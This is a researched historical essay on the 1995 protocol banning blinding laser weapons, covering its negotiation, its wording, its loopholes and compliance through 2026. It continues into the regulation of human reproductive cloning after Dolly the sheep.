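Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, dates Sweden's first proposal for a ban to 1973 but gives no details. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that government experts discussed lasers among possible "future weapons" at Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976. They had little information, and some of them thought such weapons unlikely in the near future. A few states raised the subject again in the 1978–80 negotiations that produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but found too little support to pursue it. The 1980 convention and its original protocols therefore did not cover lasers.

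In 1986 Sweden tried again, with Switzerland, at the Red Cross conference. Most governments there thought the weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the draft resolution. The conference settled for asking governments to take the utmost care in developing new weapons. Sweden raised the issue at the UN General Assembly that autumn and again in 1987, and met the same indifference. The earliest date anyone gives for a proposal is 1973, but the sustained effort that led to the ban began in 1986.

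Sweden narrowed its request in 1988. It accepted that armies could lawfully use lasers to find ranges and to dazzle, and that soldiers might sometimes be blinded as a side effect. It asked only for a ban on using lasers as weapons against people, but failed to get one in Geneva in April or in New York in June.

That September the US Army's chief lawyer approved a *Memorandum of Law* (United States, 1988), which concluded that deliberately blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. The Army's lawyers used Sweden's failed proposals for a ban as evidence. They reasoned that nobody would need a new rule if such use were already illegal, and that governments had repeatedly declined to make one.

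### The Red Cross meetings of 1989–1991

After the 1986 conference, ICRC staff searched military journals for signs that anyone was developing lasers to blind people. They found enough evidence to call a meeting of experts, which led to three more.

- **June 1989.** Specialists in lasers, eye medicine, psychology and law surveyed the technology and its likely effects. They decided that the problems were serious enough to need further study.
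- **May–June 1990.** Laser and eye specialists examined the weapons, the injuries and the possible defences. Medical experts estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of soldiers who fought without eye protection would suffer laser damage that impaired their sight. Hundreds of such patients would overwhelm any field hospital.
- **November 1990.** Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban maintained that it was no worse. Their figures showed that most casualties of ordinary weapons recover without a long-term disability.
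- **April 1991.** Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries, attending as individuals, discussed the law with scientists from the earlier meetings. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding with lasers, but a large majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new protocol to the CCW.

Human Rights Watch notes that nobody at these meetings argued that the weapons were militarily essential, although participants described several ways to use them. The lack of strong military demand mattered again in 1995.

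Agreement among experts did not move governments. The ICRC drafted a resolution condemning blinding as a method of warfare for a Red Cross conference in late 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference before delegates could negotiate the text. According to Doswald-Beck, many officials readily accepted limits that protected civilians but struggled with the idea of legal limits on the harm soldiers do to one another in battle. Lasers were a hard case for them because the weapons would not kill and could be aimed precisely.

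The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came from efforts to restrict landmines. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, and the states that supported the request wanted to tighten its rules on mines. The agenda left room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. When government experts discussed lasers in August 1994, 12 of the 13 states that spoke favoured a ban.

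### The brochure of 1994

The full findings of the expert meetings filled a book, which was of little use for persuading ministers or journalists. In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918... Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by chemical weapons in the First World War. Inside, the ICRC outlined the new weapons, explained how they destroy sight and why nobody could protect against them, and described the severe depression that often follows sudden blindness. The ICRC asked readers not to wait until large numbers of soldiers and civilians had been blinded before outlawing the practice.

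Hardly anyone had seen a person blinded by a laser weapon, whereas landmines had left thousands of visible victims. With this picture, the ICRC could show what a line of blinded men looked like and argue that public horror at gas had led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. That explanation is open to dispute. Human Rights Watch acknowledged another view, that governments banned gas because they feared retaliation, and replied that if a weapon was too cruel to suffer, it was also too cruel to use on others.

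National Red Cross societies lobbied their governments, and the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups joined the campaign. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 states supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate uses of lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits to be gained".

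### Two weapons close to sale

Between that meeting and the autumn conference, Norinco's portable laser and the US Army's rifle-mounted one turned blinding laser weapons from a distant possibility into something armies could buy.

Norinco called its weapon the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" and recommended it especially against soldiers aiming through optical sights. According to the company's specifications, which Human Rights Watch obtained, it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, injure an eye behind a seven-power telescope at up to five kilometres, and dazzle at ten. It weighed 33 kilograms with its tripod.

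The American weapon, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), was lighter at 19 kilograms. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (May 1995) explained why the Army's description of the LCMS as a weapon against optics was misleading. A beam aimed at an electronic sensor, such as a night-vision camera with a screen, would overload the sensor without hurting the operator, but a beam aimed at binoculars or a plain gunsight would pass through the glass and reach the soldier's eye. According to the Army's own legal review, which Human Rights Watch obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, the LCMS could burn out a retina up to 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) away.

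Arkin puts the first production contract at $12 million for 20 weapons, within a planned programme of $250 million. Human Rights Watch's September figures are higher, at $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 low-power training units, and $275 million for a programme of about 2,500 weapons. The LCMS would have been the first American laser weapon of its kind to reach full-scale production.

Doswald-Beck thinks this helped the campaign, though it looked like bad news. Many ministries had still believed that such weapons were far off, if they came at all, and they could no longer say so. Norinco's sales effort also showed that blinding lasers would spread beyond a few advanced armies. A government with no plans to build them now had to consider that its neighbours, or a guerrilla group, might buy them. No army yet depended on the weapons, so governments could still ban them without taking anything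 away from their own troops.

### The American reversal

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had been pressing for a change of policy since the winter. They wrote to President Clinton and his secretaries of state and defense, asking them to support a ban. Clinton replied on 1 February 1995 that negotiations on lasers might divert attention from landmines. Peters, who had worked as a consultant to Human Rights Watch, finds this unconvincing, since the three legislators were also among the leading campaigners against mines.

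In January the military sent three experimental lasers to Somalia, where marines were covering the withdrawal of UN forces. The commander there, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to dazzle anyone with them, but marines used one to shine a spot of light on the chest of a man in a threatening crowd, and people fled. Arkin reports that Zinni's order added to the pressure for a review of laser policy.

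In its May report, Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public, and warned that the Army was about to approve production of the LCMS. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further approaches by the ICRC with prompting a high-level study in the Department of Defense. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress (48 by Human Rights Watch's count) wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry asking him to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. They added that it wasn't enough to forbid lasers "designed" for use against people, because nearly all lasers can damage eyesight.

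Arkin describes an intense and often emotional debate inside the Pentagon that summer. Assistant Secretary H. Allen Holmes maintained that the department had no lasers intended primarily to blind people permanently, while other officials still opposed a protocol. The decision went to Perry and General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who personally agreed on new wording. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them.

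The most detailed accounts of this reversal come from people who worked for a ban. Doswald-Beck represented the ICRC, and Arkin, like Peters, was a consultant to Human Rights Watch. They may overrate the campaign's influence, but they also report evidence that the Pentagon had little to lose from a ban. Perry found that few senior officers supported blinding as a method of war. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

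The weapons had practical drawbacks. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and a soldier who fired one could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. Long-range guided weapons did much of the same work better. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one, and early field tests of the LCMS had failed because it was too heavy. American troops also had reason to fear other countries' lasers. According to a Marine Corps planning document, marines who used binoculars or rangefinders when facing an enemy already risked permanent blindness. The campaign probably led Perry to take up the question in the summer of 1995, and he could give the weapons up so quickly partly because their value was doubtful.

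The new policy covered only "unenhanced vision", which left out anyone looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had chosen the phrase to protect the LCMS. The Army had signed its production contract on 31 August, the day before Perry's announcement.

### The case against a ban, and the replies

The simplest objection to a ban was that it is better to blind soldiers than to kill them. The Army's lawyers had argued in 1988 that bullets, shell fragments and mines also blind people but often kill as well, so an injury from a laser was more humane. They added that no rule of war required wounds to heal when the fighting ended, and that the US government rated blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities in its disability tables.

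Campaigners replied that blinding should not be compared with death, because most people hit by conventional weapons survive. The ICRC estimated that 60 per cent of war casualties survive and fully recover, and Peters notes that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. Campaigners also argued that armies would use lasers alongside guns rather than instead of them. An attacker could not tell from a distance whether a laser had worked, so he would probably shoot as well, and a newly blinded soldier could neither defend himself nor find cover. The ICRC expected lasers to leave many more survivors blind without reducing the number of deaths.

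That reply is strong for ordinary battles but weaker for peacekeeping, where some American officers hoped lasers would let troops avoid shooting. Human Rights Watch answered that opponents there have few electronic sensors, so soldiers would be aiming at eyes. This shows that the blinding would be deliberate, but not that it would be crueler than shooting. For those missions, the case for a ban depended more on the danger of the weapons spreading and on the belief that deliberate blinding is abhorrent whatever the alternative.

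The Army's lawyers also saw a contradiction in the proposed rule. A soldier riding on a tank might lawfully be blinded by a rangefinder aimed at the tank, but aiming a laser at another soldier walking ten metres away would be a crime. The ICRC answered that the laws of war already make this kind of distinction. They forbid attacks on civilians but permit some attacks on military targets in which civilians die. It can be hard to prove which kind of attack took place, but few people conclude that the rule is worthless.

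The United States and Britain worried more about their own troops, who might face war crimes charges if they accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder. British delegates said they would have to restrict ordinary lasers to avoid this risk, and that this would make other weapons less accurate. German delegates answered that governments should think first of the soldiers who might be blinded. Other supporters of a ban pointed out that prosecutors would have to prove intent, as they do for many crimes, and that the draft already made an exception for accidental blinding.

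Campaigners wanted a rule based on purpose, which would ban using lasers as weapons against eyesight but still allow using them to aim weapons. They thought rangefinders and target designators could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Human Rights Watch noted that the US Army already made this distinction, since it had prepared legal reviews of the LCMS and other laser weapons but not of its rangefinders. An army could evade such a rule, though, by saying that it built a laser to attack optics.

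### Consensus in Vienna

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. The United States no longer objected to a protocol, but China could still have blocked one under the consensus rule and had not made its position clear. On the second day, its delegate said that China was ready to negotiate. Delegates accepted a narrower text than many of them wanted, and the committee on lasers finished on 6 October. The conference adopted Protocol IV a week later. According to Arkin, 44 nations approved it, including the United States.

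The conference was called to deal with landmines, but the talks on them ended in deadlock. Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, a summary for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, records that delegates completed only one of their two main tasks, the laser protocol. Clinton's fear that lasers would distract from mines had some basis, since diplomats' time is limited, but Doswald-Beck does not blame any of the deadlock on the laser talks, which took up only a few half-day sessions.

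Deputy Secretary of Defense John White ordered an end to the LCMS programme on 5 October, while the delegates were settling the text. The Pentagon announced the decision on 12 October, the day before the conference adopted the protocol. A spokesman said Perry wanted the United States to take a lead by "swearing off the development and use of lasers intentionally designed to blind people". The Army had already spent $23 million on the weapon and was due to spend another $17 million, according to a news report from the time, The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*.

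Perry's policy of 1 September did not clearly require this, and neither did the protocol, which exempts lasers used against optical equipment. The Army had said the LCMS was for that use, so it could have argued for keeping it. The weapon worked well enough for the Army to sign a production contract five weeks before White stopped the programme. Doubts about its usefulness made his decision easier, but they had not stopped the Army from ordering it.

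## What the blinding laser protocol forbids and how it has been kept since 1995

The United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (1995), the conference document that contains Protocol IV, uses four articles and fewer than 200 words to set out the rules that delegates approved in Vienna. A few governments settled the hardest passages among themselves on the evening of 3 October 1995, and fifteen states said afterwards that the text was weaker than they had wanted.

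### The four articles

Article 1 forbids states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. It also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone.

The words "specifically designed" came from the Pentagon's new policy, and Doswald-Beck reports that delegations disagreed about what they meant. The Americans took them to cover any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions. The French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second use, such as jamming sensors. The British would have preferred "primarily". The ICRC's delegate objected to basing a prohibition on a word that was ambiguous and hard to translate, and the others agreed to write the American reading into the text.

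The word "designed" still made Article 1 depend on the purpose of the people who built the weapon, and nobody at the conference proposed a limit on power or wavelength instead. Norinco's sales leaflet, which mentioned injuring an enemy's eyes, would have been good evidence of that purpose. A company that sold the same device as a defence against gunsights would be much harder to accuse.

"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation explained that it wanted the phrase so that the ban would not cover lasers that counter optical systems. Article 1 therefore seems to have kept the Pentagon policy's gap for people using binoculars or gunsights.

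Article 2 applies to every military laser, including rangefinders. States must take "all feasible precautions", including training their troops, to avoid permanently blinding people. An earlier draft banned the use of laser beams against eyesight as a method of warfare, which would have covered a soldier who turned his rangefinder on an enemy's face. Britain and the United States, worried about war crimes charges, wanted the duty to fall on states rather than soldiers. Germany suggested forbidding orders to blind. China replied that this was too lenient because it would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. The final wording came from informal talks that Sweden had requested, and even Doswald-Beck could not establish how the negotiators arrived at it.

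Article 2 does not expressly forbid soldiers from blinding someone with an ordinary laser, but Doswald-Beck reads it as ruling out any order to do so. Some delegates told her informally that the precautions it requires could include switching to eye-safe rangefinders. When the United States joined in 2009, it attached an understanding that commanders should be judged only on the information reasonably available to them when they acted.

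Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Negotiators added the phrase about optical equipment on the same evening, apparently so that certain delegations could accept Article 2. Doswald-Beck argues that the loophole is smaller than it looks. Under this reading, the exemption covers bystanders blinded by a laser aimed at a camera, but not a person using binoculars that are targeted, because the laser hits the user's eyes directly. A Vice article on military lasers concluded instead that blinding a person using binoculars would appear to be acceptable. Doswald-Beck's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "incidental" better, though Article 1's limit to unenhanced vision gives some support to the opposing view.

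Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, and sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200, measured with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have counted fewer injuries as blindness. The ICRC brought a leading specialist on laser injuries, Professor Marshall, to Vienna, and he advised against using any such figure. Acuity measures blur, which suits cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether somebody had broken the rule, and one said its weapons designers needed it too.

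The protocol's definition of blindness excludes some serious eye injuries, such as one that an American soldier suffered in the Gulf War, before the protocol existed. *Laser Eye Injuries in Military Occupations* (Harris, Lincoln and colleagues, 2003) reports that he was watching a position about 3,000 metres away with his left eye through a seven-power scope when he saw an orange-red flash, probably from a ruby laser. The acuity of that eye fell to 10/400, he still had a blind spot in the centre of his vision six months later, and he was medically discharged. He would not count as blind under Article 4, because his right eye was better than normal. The scope would also have put him outside Article 1.

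### Production, research and inspection

The protocol forbids only the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons. Austria secured the ban on transfer by pointing out that a member could otherwise give the weapons to a country that had not joined and was free to use them. The chairman's draft also included a ban on production, in square brackets to mark it as disputed, but the objections about verification and lack of time kept it out of the final text. The conference instead declared that it recognised the need for a "total prohibition" and noted that a later conference might consider production and stockpiling again.

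Austria also proposed an article under which states would consult one another about problems in applying the protocol. India supported it strongly and hardly anyone opposed it, but delegates had used up their time on Article 2. As a result, the protocol provides for no inspections and does not require governments to answer complaints. A state can design, build, test and store blinding lasers without breaching the protocol.

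The protocol does not restrict research either. Dan Drollette, who edited a laser magazine in the early 2000s, recalled in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Air Force researchers kept turning up at laser conferences after the ban. Drollette (2014) reports that in 2000 some of them told interviewers that they had to find out which laser settings damage the eye most in order to protect American soldiers. They admitted that the work could easily be used to blind an enemy. Drollette suspects that protection was partly a pretext. But the need for it was also real, since six of the ten injuries that Harris and colleagues describe involved poor training or badly designed equipment, and none of the victims was wearing eye protection. The same experiments can serve both protection and attack, so a ban on the research would have been hard to write even if governments had wanted one.

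Blinding lasers are therefore an example of research that states gave up without promising to. The Pentagon's decision to stop developing them was American policy, so a later administration could reverse it without leaving the treaty.

The protocol also left out civil wars, though delegates had agreed that it should cover them. The CCW at that time applied to wars between states, and the delegates planned to extend the laser rules by borrowing wording from the new landmine text, but the landmine talks collapsed. More than a dozen members, including Germany, Canada and Australia, have since declared that they will observe the rules in peacetime or in all circumstances. China has made no such declaration, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*.

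### The gap between dazzling and blinding

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm sight temporarily. Dazzlers are legal because Article 1 covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. But as Doswald-Beck noted in 1996, any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

A laser beam spreads as it travels. If it widens by one metre for every thousand metres, and its small starting width is ignored, it is 5 centimetres across at 50 metres and 30 centimetres across at 300 metres. The beam at 300 metres is 6 times as wide and covers 36 times the area, so the light is 36 times as intense at 50 metres. This ratio is the same for any rate of spread, as long as spreading accounts for nearly all of the beam's width. Very close to the device, the starting width matters, and the intensity rises more slowly as the distance shrinks.

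A beam aimed at a driver 300 metres away becomes 36 times as strong if the driver keeps coming and reaches 50 metres. British troops in Afghanistan used a dazzler with an effective range of about 300 metres, and Drollette writes that a light bright enough to dazzle at that distance can do permanent damage at 50. Hardly any setting is safe and useful at both distances, and binoculars or a dark night make the problem worse.

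Manufacturers have responded by adding automatic cut-offs. One American model, the LA9, has an output of 250 milliwatts, at least 50 times that of a classroom pointer. A built-in radar turns it off if anyone comes within 41 metres, the distance at which the beam becomes dangerous to the eye. This is the kind of practical measure that Article 2 calls for, but the protocol does not require any particular safeguard. If a soldier deliberately fired a dazzler without a cut-off into someone's face from ten metres, Article 1 would not apply because the weapon was not designed to blind, and Article 2 would not apply to him because it is addressed to governments.

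American soldiers in Iraq accidentally injured themselves and one another with green laser dazzlers. They had been using the dazzlers for about two years, mainly to get the attention of drivers approaching checkpoints and convoys, when Stars and Stripes (2009), the US military's newspaper, reported on the accidents. One Army command had recorded 64 laser incidents since November 2008, with 45 injuries to soldiers, two of them permanent. One of the two permanently injured soldiers had fired his dazzler at a fast-approaching vehicle from behind a bulletproof window, which reflected the beam into his eye. The other was on guard in a tower when someone in a convoy entering a base hit him with a beam. One of the two was left legally blind in one eye.

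The military knew of no injuries to Iraqis, and the newspaper could not get a reliable estimate from Baghdad hospitals or human rights campaigners. This is weak evidence that no Iraqis were injured, because nobody was examining the Iraqi drivers who were the lasers' intended targets, whereas the 45 soldiers had army doctors and a reporting system. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch complained that the line between dazzling and blinding lasers was "disconcertingly unclear" and feared that armies could easily use dazzlers to blind people on purpose.

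None of these accidents breached the protocol, but they show that states can follow the letter of a ban on blinding weapons while lasers continue to blind people.

### The record up to 2026

The protocol needed twenty members to take effect and had them by 1998. China joined in November of that year, Britain and Russia in 1999, and the United States only in January 2009, more than thirteen years after Perry changed its policy. Singapore joined in 2023 and Trinidad and Tobago in 2024, bringing the total from 109 to 111, the current figure in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong, as do India, Pakistan and Israel. South Korea belongs to the CCW but has never accepted Protocol IV, and Iran and North Korea have not joined the CCW.

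Doswald-Beck wrote in 1996 that there were "indications" Norinco had withdrawn its laser weapon from the market, and knew of no evidence that anyone else was still pursuing a laser weapon for use against people. There were no inspections, so nobody could confirm what had happened to the units or the designs.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, makes the strongest claim about compliance. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she calls the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. She writes that no signatory has ever violated it and that no state has ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict.

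Doswald-Beck's second claim, that this was the first weapon since 1868 to be banned before anyone had used it in battle, is stronger than the evidence allows. Harris and colleagues list several reports from before the protocol. Chinese doctors described laser eye injuries from the war with Vietnam in the late 1970s, many Iranian soldiers came back from the war with Iraq with injuries that looked like laser damage, and Soviet forces reportedly used lasers against fighters in Afghanistan. Some or all of these injuries may have come from rangefinders, which blind just as well as weapons do, but that is hard to establish decades later.

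Her first claim, about violations, needs checking against events since 2015. The most direct accusation came from a columnist for VERA Files, a Philippine news organisation, who alleged that a Chinese vessel fired a "military-grade blinding laser" at a Philippine Coast Guard ship in the South China Sea on 6 February 2023. Both countries belong to the protocol, and the columnist thought the visual evidence proved a violation. Pictures of a beam can show who fired it, but proving a breach of Article 1 would also require evidence that the laser was designed to blind permanently. It is also doubtful that the protocol applied, since the two countries were not at war. The incident remains an allegation. Because the protocol makes nobody responsible for proving violations, Crootof's finding is best read as meaning that none has been proven.

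Lasers also often hit aircraft, mostly because civilians point them at the sky. Washenko (2026), in *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*, counts 4,470 strikes reported to the US aviation regulator in 2026 by mid-September. Cohen (2023), in *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge*, reported that the US Air Force was buying protective glasses for its crews, who are also affected. The protocol binds governments, so a civilian who points a laser at an aircraft does not break it. Cheap lasers have spread widely despite the ban, although not as the purpose-built weapons that campaigners had in mind in 1995.

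Armies and navies have begun to use lasers to destroy targets. In late 2014 the US Navy declared a $40 million laser aboard the USS *Ponce* ready for combat against aircraft and small boats. In February 2026 the American military used a laser to bring down a drone in Texas that turned out to belong to the US border agency, as Funk and Toropin (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*. These weapons are lawful because their purpose is to burn the target, but they endanger the eyes of anyone nearby. Harris and colleagues put the most hazardous class of lasers at half a watt and above, where even light scattered off a surface may do harm, and a beam that can burn through a drone is far stronger. If one of these weapons blinds a bystander, Article 3 will probably cover it, and the dispute will be over whether the operators took the precautions that Article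 2 requires.

### Why states have kept to it

The stigma against deliberate blinding seems to be real. Doswald-Beck observed in 1996 that governments were following the general intent of the protocol instead of exploiting its wording. Her best example was the American cancellation of a rifle-mounted laser that the text arguably allowed. When the Navy announced its laser in 2014, Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder told the *Washington Post* that it would comply with the Geneva Convention, "which prohibits weapons that blind". *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, an article on the national security law website Just Security, points out that he had the wrong treaty and that no treaty contains so broad a ban. Klunder had good reason to sound scrupulous when presenting a new weapon, but his mistake also suggests that he accepted the rule, since people who resent a rule don't usually believe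 it is stricter than it is.

Crootof puts more weight on the weapon's modest value. She grants that blinding lasers might be effective, but says troops can often achieve the same thing with a dazzler. States also knew what they were giving up, because the weapon's uses and effects were limited and predictable. Michael Matheson, who led the American delegation in 1995, said at a 2022 webinar that the protocol's narrow scope had helped win over reluctant states, according to a UNODA summary.

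American troops in Iraq began using dazzlers around 2007, twelve years after the vote in Vienna. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s and then dropped it, so the idea was familiar. But soldiers in 1995 did not already carry an equally good alternative to blinding lasers, so that cannot be why any army gave them up. Low military value probably explains more of the decision. Dazzlers help to explain why demand did not return when American troops spent years at checkpoints and needed something stronger than shouting but less than shooting. Stigma explains why governments have stayed well within the protocol's limits, which the other two explanations do not.

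For these reasons, compliance has been a fairly easy test. No country has had to keep the protocol while losing a war that blinding lasers might have won. Its members have also avoided examining it closely. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said at the same webinar that fear of reopening negotiations had made it difficult for them to discuss how the protocol was working. Another speaker, Peter Herby, thought a review conference could discuss dazzling without changing the text. Changing the text would require consensus, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that talks under the same rule achieved little in November 2026.

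### A laser may kill but not blind

The law allows a gunner to burn an enemy soldier to death with a laser, but not to use a laser built to blind him. Crootof calls this distinction "morally bizarre", though explicable. The Just Security article goes further and asks whether the law obliges armies to kill people they could have disabled instead. It is especially critical of the ICRC, which had justified the ban partly by claiming that a blinded person is "virtually unable to work or to function independently". Many blind people do both, and the article rightly treats the claim as both wrong and insulting.

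The ban does not depend on that claim. The laws of war have long forbidden weapons that cause more suffering than their military purpose requires. A laser that blinds an attacker for fifteen minutes stops him as well as one that blinds him for life, so the permanent injury adds nothing to the defence, and it stays with him after the war. Permanent blinding does have a military use in a long campaign, because it keeps a soldier from returning to fight, and there the objection has some force. But the lasers that kill are large, expensive machines mounted on ships and vehicles, while one person can carry a laser that destroys a retina. Legalising portable blinding lasers would do little for the few people at risk of being burned and would put many more at risk of being blinded.

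The sequel, Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, argues more broadly that a ban on a particular technology reflects a "snapshot in time" of what people knew and may look foolish once science has advanced. It suggests that developments such as bionic eyes have already undermined the case against blinding lasers, and that law should regulate the effects of weapons instead of the weapons themselves. This criticism fits Protocol IV poorly, because Article 4 already defines blindness by its effect. If surgeons learned to restore a burned retina, the injury would no longer be "irreversible and uncorrectable", and the ban would stop covering a laser that caused it, without any amendment to the protocol.

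There is some evidence from Iraq on whether the ban has pushed soldiers into killing. Marines there asked for dazzlers because drivers kept running through checkpoints and troops were shooting at them. *Pentagon delayed using laser dazzers in Iraq*, a page on a laser-safety website, reports that the devices arrived nine months late and that the journalist David Axe estimated troops had shot dead as many as 50 civilians in the meantime. The page attributes the delay to bureaucracy, and Protocol IV allowed the Pentagon to send dazzlers from the start.

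## Human reproductive cloning since Dolly the sheep

Governments banned blinding lasers when two of the weapons were close to sale, but they acted against human cloning at a much earlier stage of development. Many of the cloning laws date from the few years after Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997, when nobody could keep a cloned human embryo alive for even five days. Scientists did not obtain stem cells from one until 2013. No cloned child has been confirmed, but before 2013 the laws may have had little to do with that.

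### How Dolly was made

An udder cell has the same genes as the fertilised egg it descends from, but it uses only the ones an udder cell needs. Biologists didn't know whether a cell from an adult mammal could go back to the beginning and produce a whole animal. Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, showed that it could. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, described the steps:

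1. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, then cut the serum in the dish from 10% to 0.5% for five days. The starved cells stopped dividing, which the team thought made their genes easier to reset.
2. They took unfertilised eggs from ewes of another breed and removed the nucleus from each.
3. They put an udder cell beside each emptied egg and applied electric pulses. The pulses fused the two and started the egg dividing, as a sperm normally would.
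4. They kept the embryos for six days in the tied-off oviducts of living sheep.
5. They transferred the embryos that had developed far enough to the wombs of other ewes.

The team obtained 277 fused eggs. Of these, 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and one of the 13 ewes that received them became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly. Oxford University Press' textbook page *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning* gives the starting number of eggs as 434, though it wrongly states that all 277 fused eggs were transferred into ewes. Dolly was therefore one success in 434 eggs, in 277 fused eggs or in 29 transferred embryos, and people who quote a success rate for cloning don't always say which they mean.

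The ewe that bore Dolly was a Scottish Blackface, but Dolly was visibly a Finn Dorset, like the ewe that supplied the udder cells. Dolly's DNA also matched those cells at four markers.

Wilmut and colleagues cloned Dolly from an adult cell and other lambs from fetal and embryonic cells. Across all three kinds of cell, 62% of the fetuses detected on early scans died before birth, compared with about 6% after natural mating. One of the eight lambs born alive died within minutes. No fertility clinic could accept such losses, though sheep breeders might.

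### The biologists' moratorium of 1997

American biologists declared a moratorium on human cloning within months of the news about Dolly, though Hank Greely, in his 2015 essay for Stanford Law School, could recall no formal call for one. In the Society for Developmental Biology's *Voluntary Moratorium On Cloning Human Beings*, the society's members pledged not to clone people for five years and to consider an extension afterwards. They cited the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s as evidence that a voluntary halt works. About a quarter of the members voted on the moratorium, and 93% of those approved it.

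That September the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), an alliance of 14 societies with more than 52,000 scientists, adopted the same resolution. According to the Society for Developmental Biology's *FASEB Endorses Voluntary Moratorium On Cloning Human Beings* (1997), FASEB's president said he wanted to reassure Americans that biologists had no intention of cloning anyone, and to keep Congress from passing a badly worded law that would stop useful research. The resolution covered only implanting a cloned embryo to produce a birth, so research cloning could continue.

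The American Medical Association also called for a five-year moratorium in February 1998 and urged Congress not to hinder research, as the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Seeks 5-Year Cloning Moratorium* reported. European fertility specialists adopted their own five-year moratorium in 1999, and their society, ESHRE (2003), announced that the moratorium would continue.

The scientists gave up very little by making these promises. In 1974 laboratories had been preparing to do the experiments they stopped, whereas the developmental biologists said in their resolution that they had no wish to clone people. The moratorium also did not bind those who did want to clone people, most of whom worked outside mainstream science. The US National Academies, which advise the government, thought a voluntary halt would probably fail for a similar reason. Private fertility clinics already had much of the necessary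 equipment and skill, and many were not subject to federal rules.

In *U.S. Policy-makers Should Ban Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a National Academies expert panel recommended a legal ban with substantial penalties. The panel wanted Congress to review the law within five years, but to reconsider the prohibition only if cloning looked safe and effective and a broad national debate favoured a change. Those conditions made the proposed ban in effect a moratorium. The panel based its argument entirely on the danger to women and children, and took no position on whether safe cloning would be acceptable.

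### Funding rules, the FDA and national laws

President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning on 4 March 1997 and asked privately funded scientists to hold off while an ethics commission studied it. In June the commission recommended a law with an expiry date, but Congress has never passed one. Nearly every member opposed cloned babies, but Scientific American's *A Patchwork of Laws* explains that some wanted to ban all cloning and others only reproductive cloning, and neither group could pass its version. In 2007 the House of Representatives rejected a bill against reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204, according to *Part Four* of a report in The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes all human cloning.

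The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, filled part of the gap. In January 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being within two years. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that an FDA official later called this the agency's signal to act. That October the FDA sent its *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998) to the boards that review research on people. The agency wrote that anyone who wanted to clone a person must apply for permission, as the maker of an experimental drug does, and that it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions".

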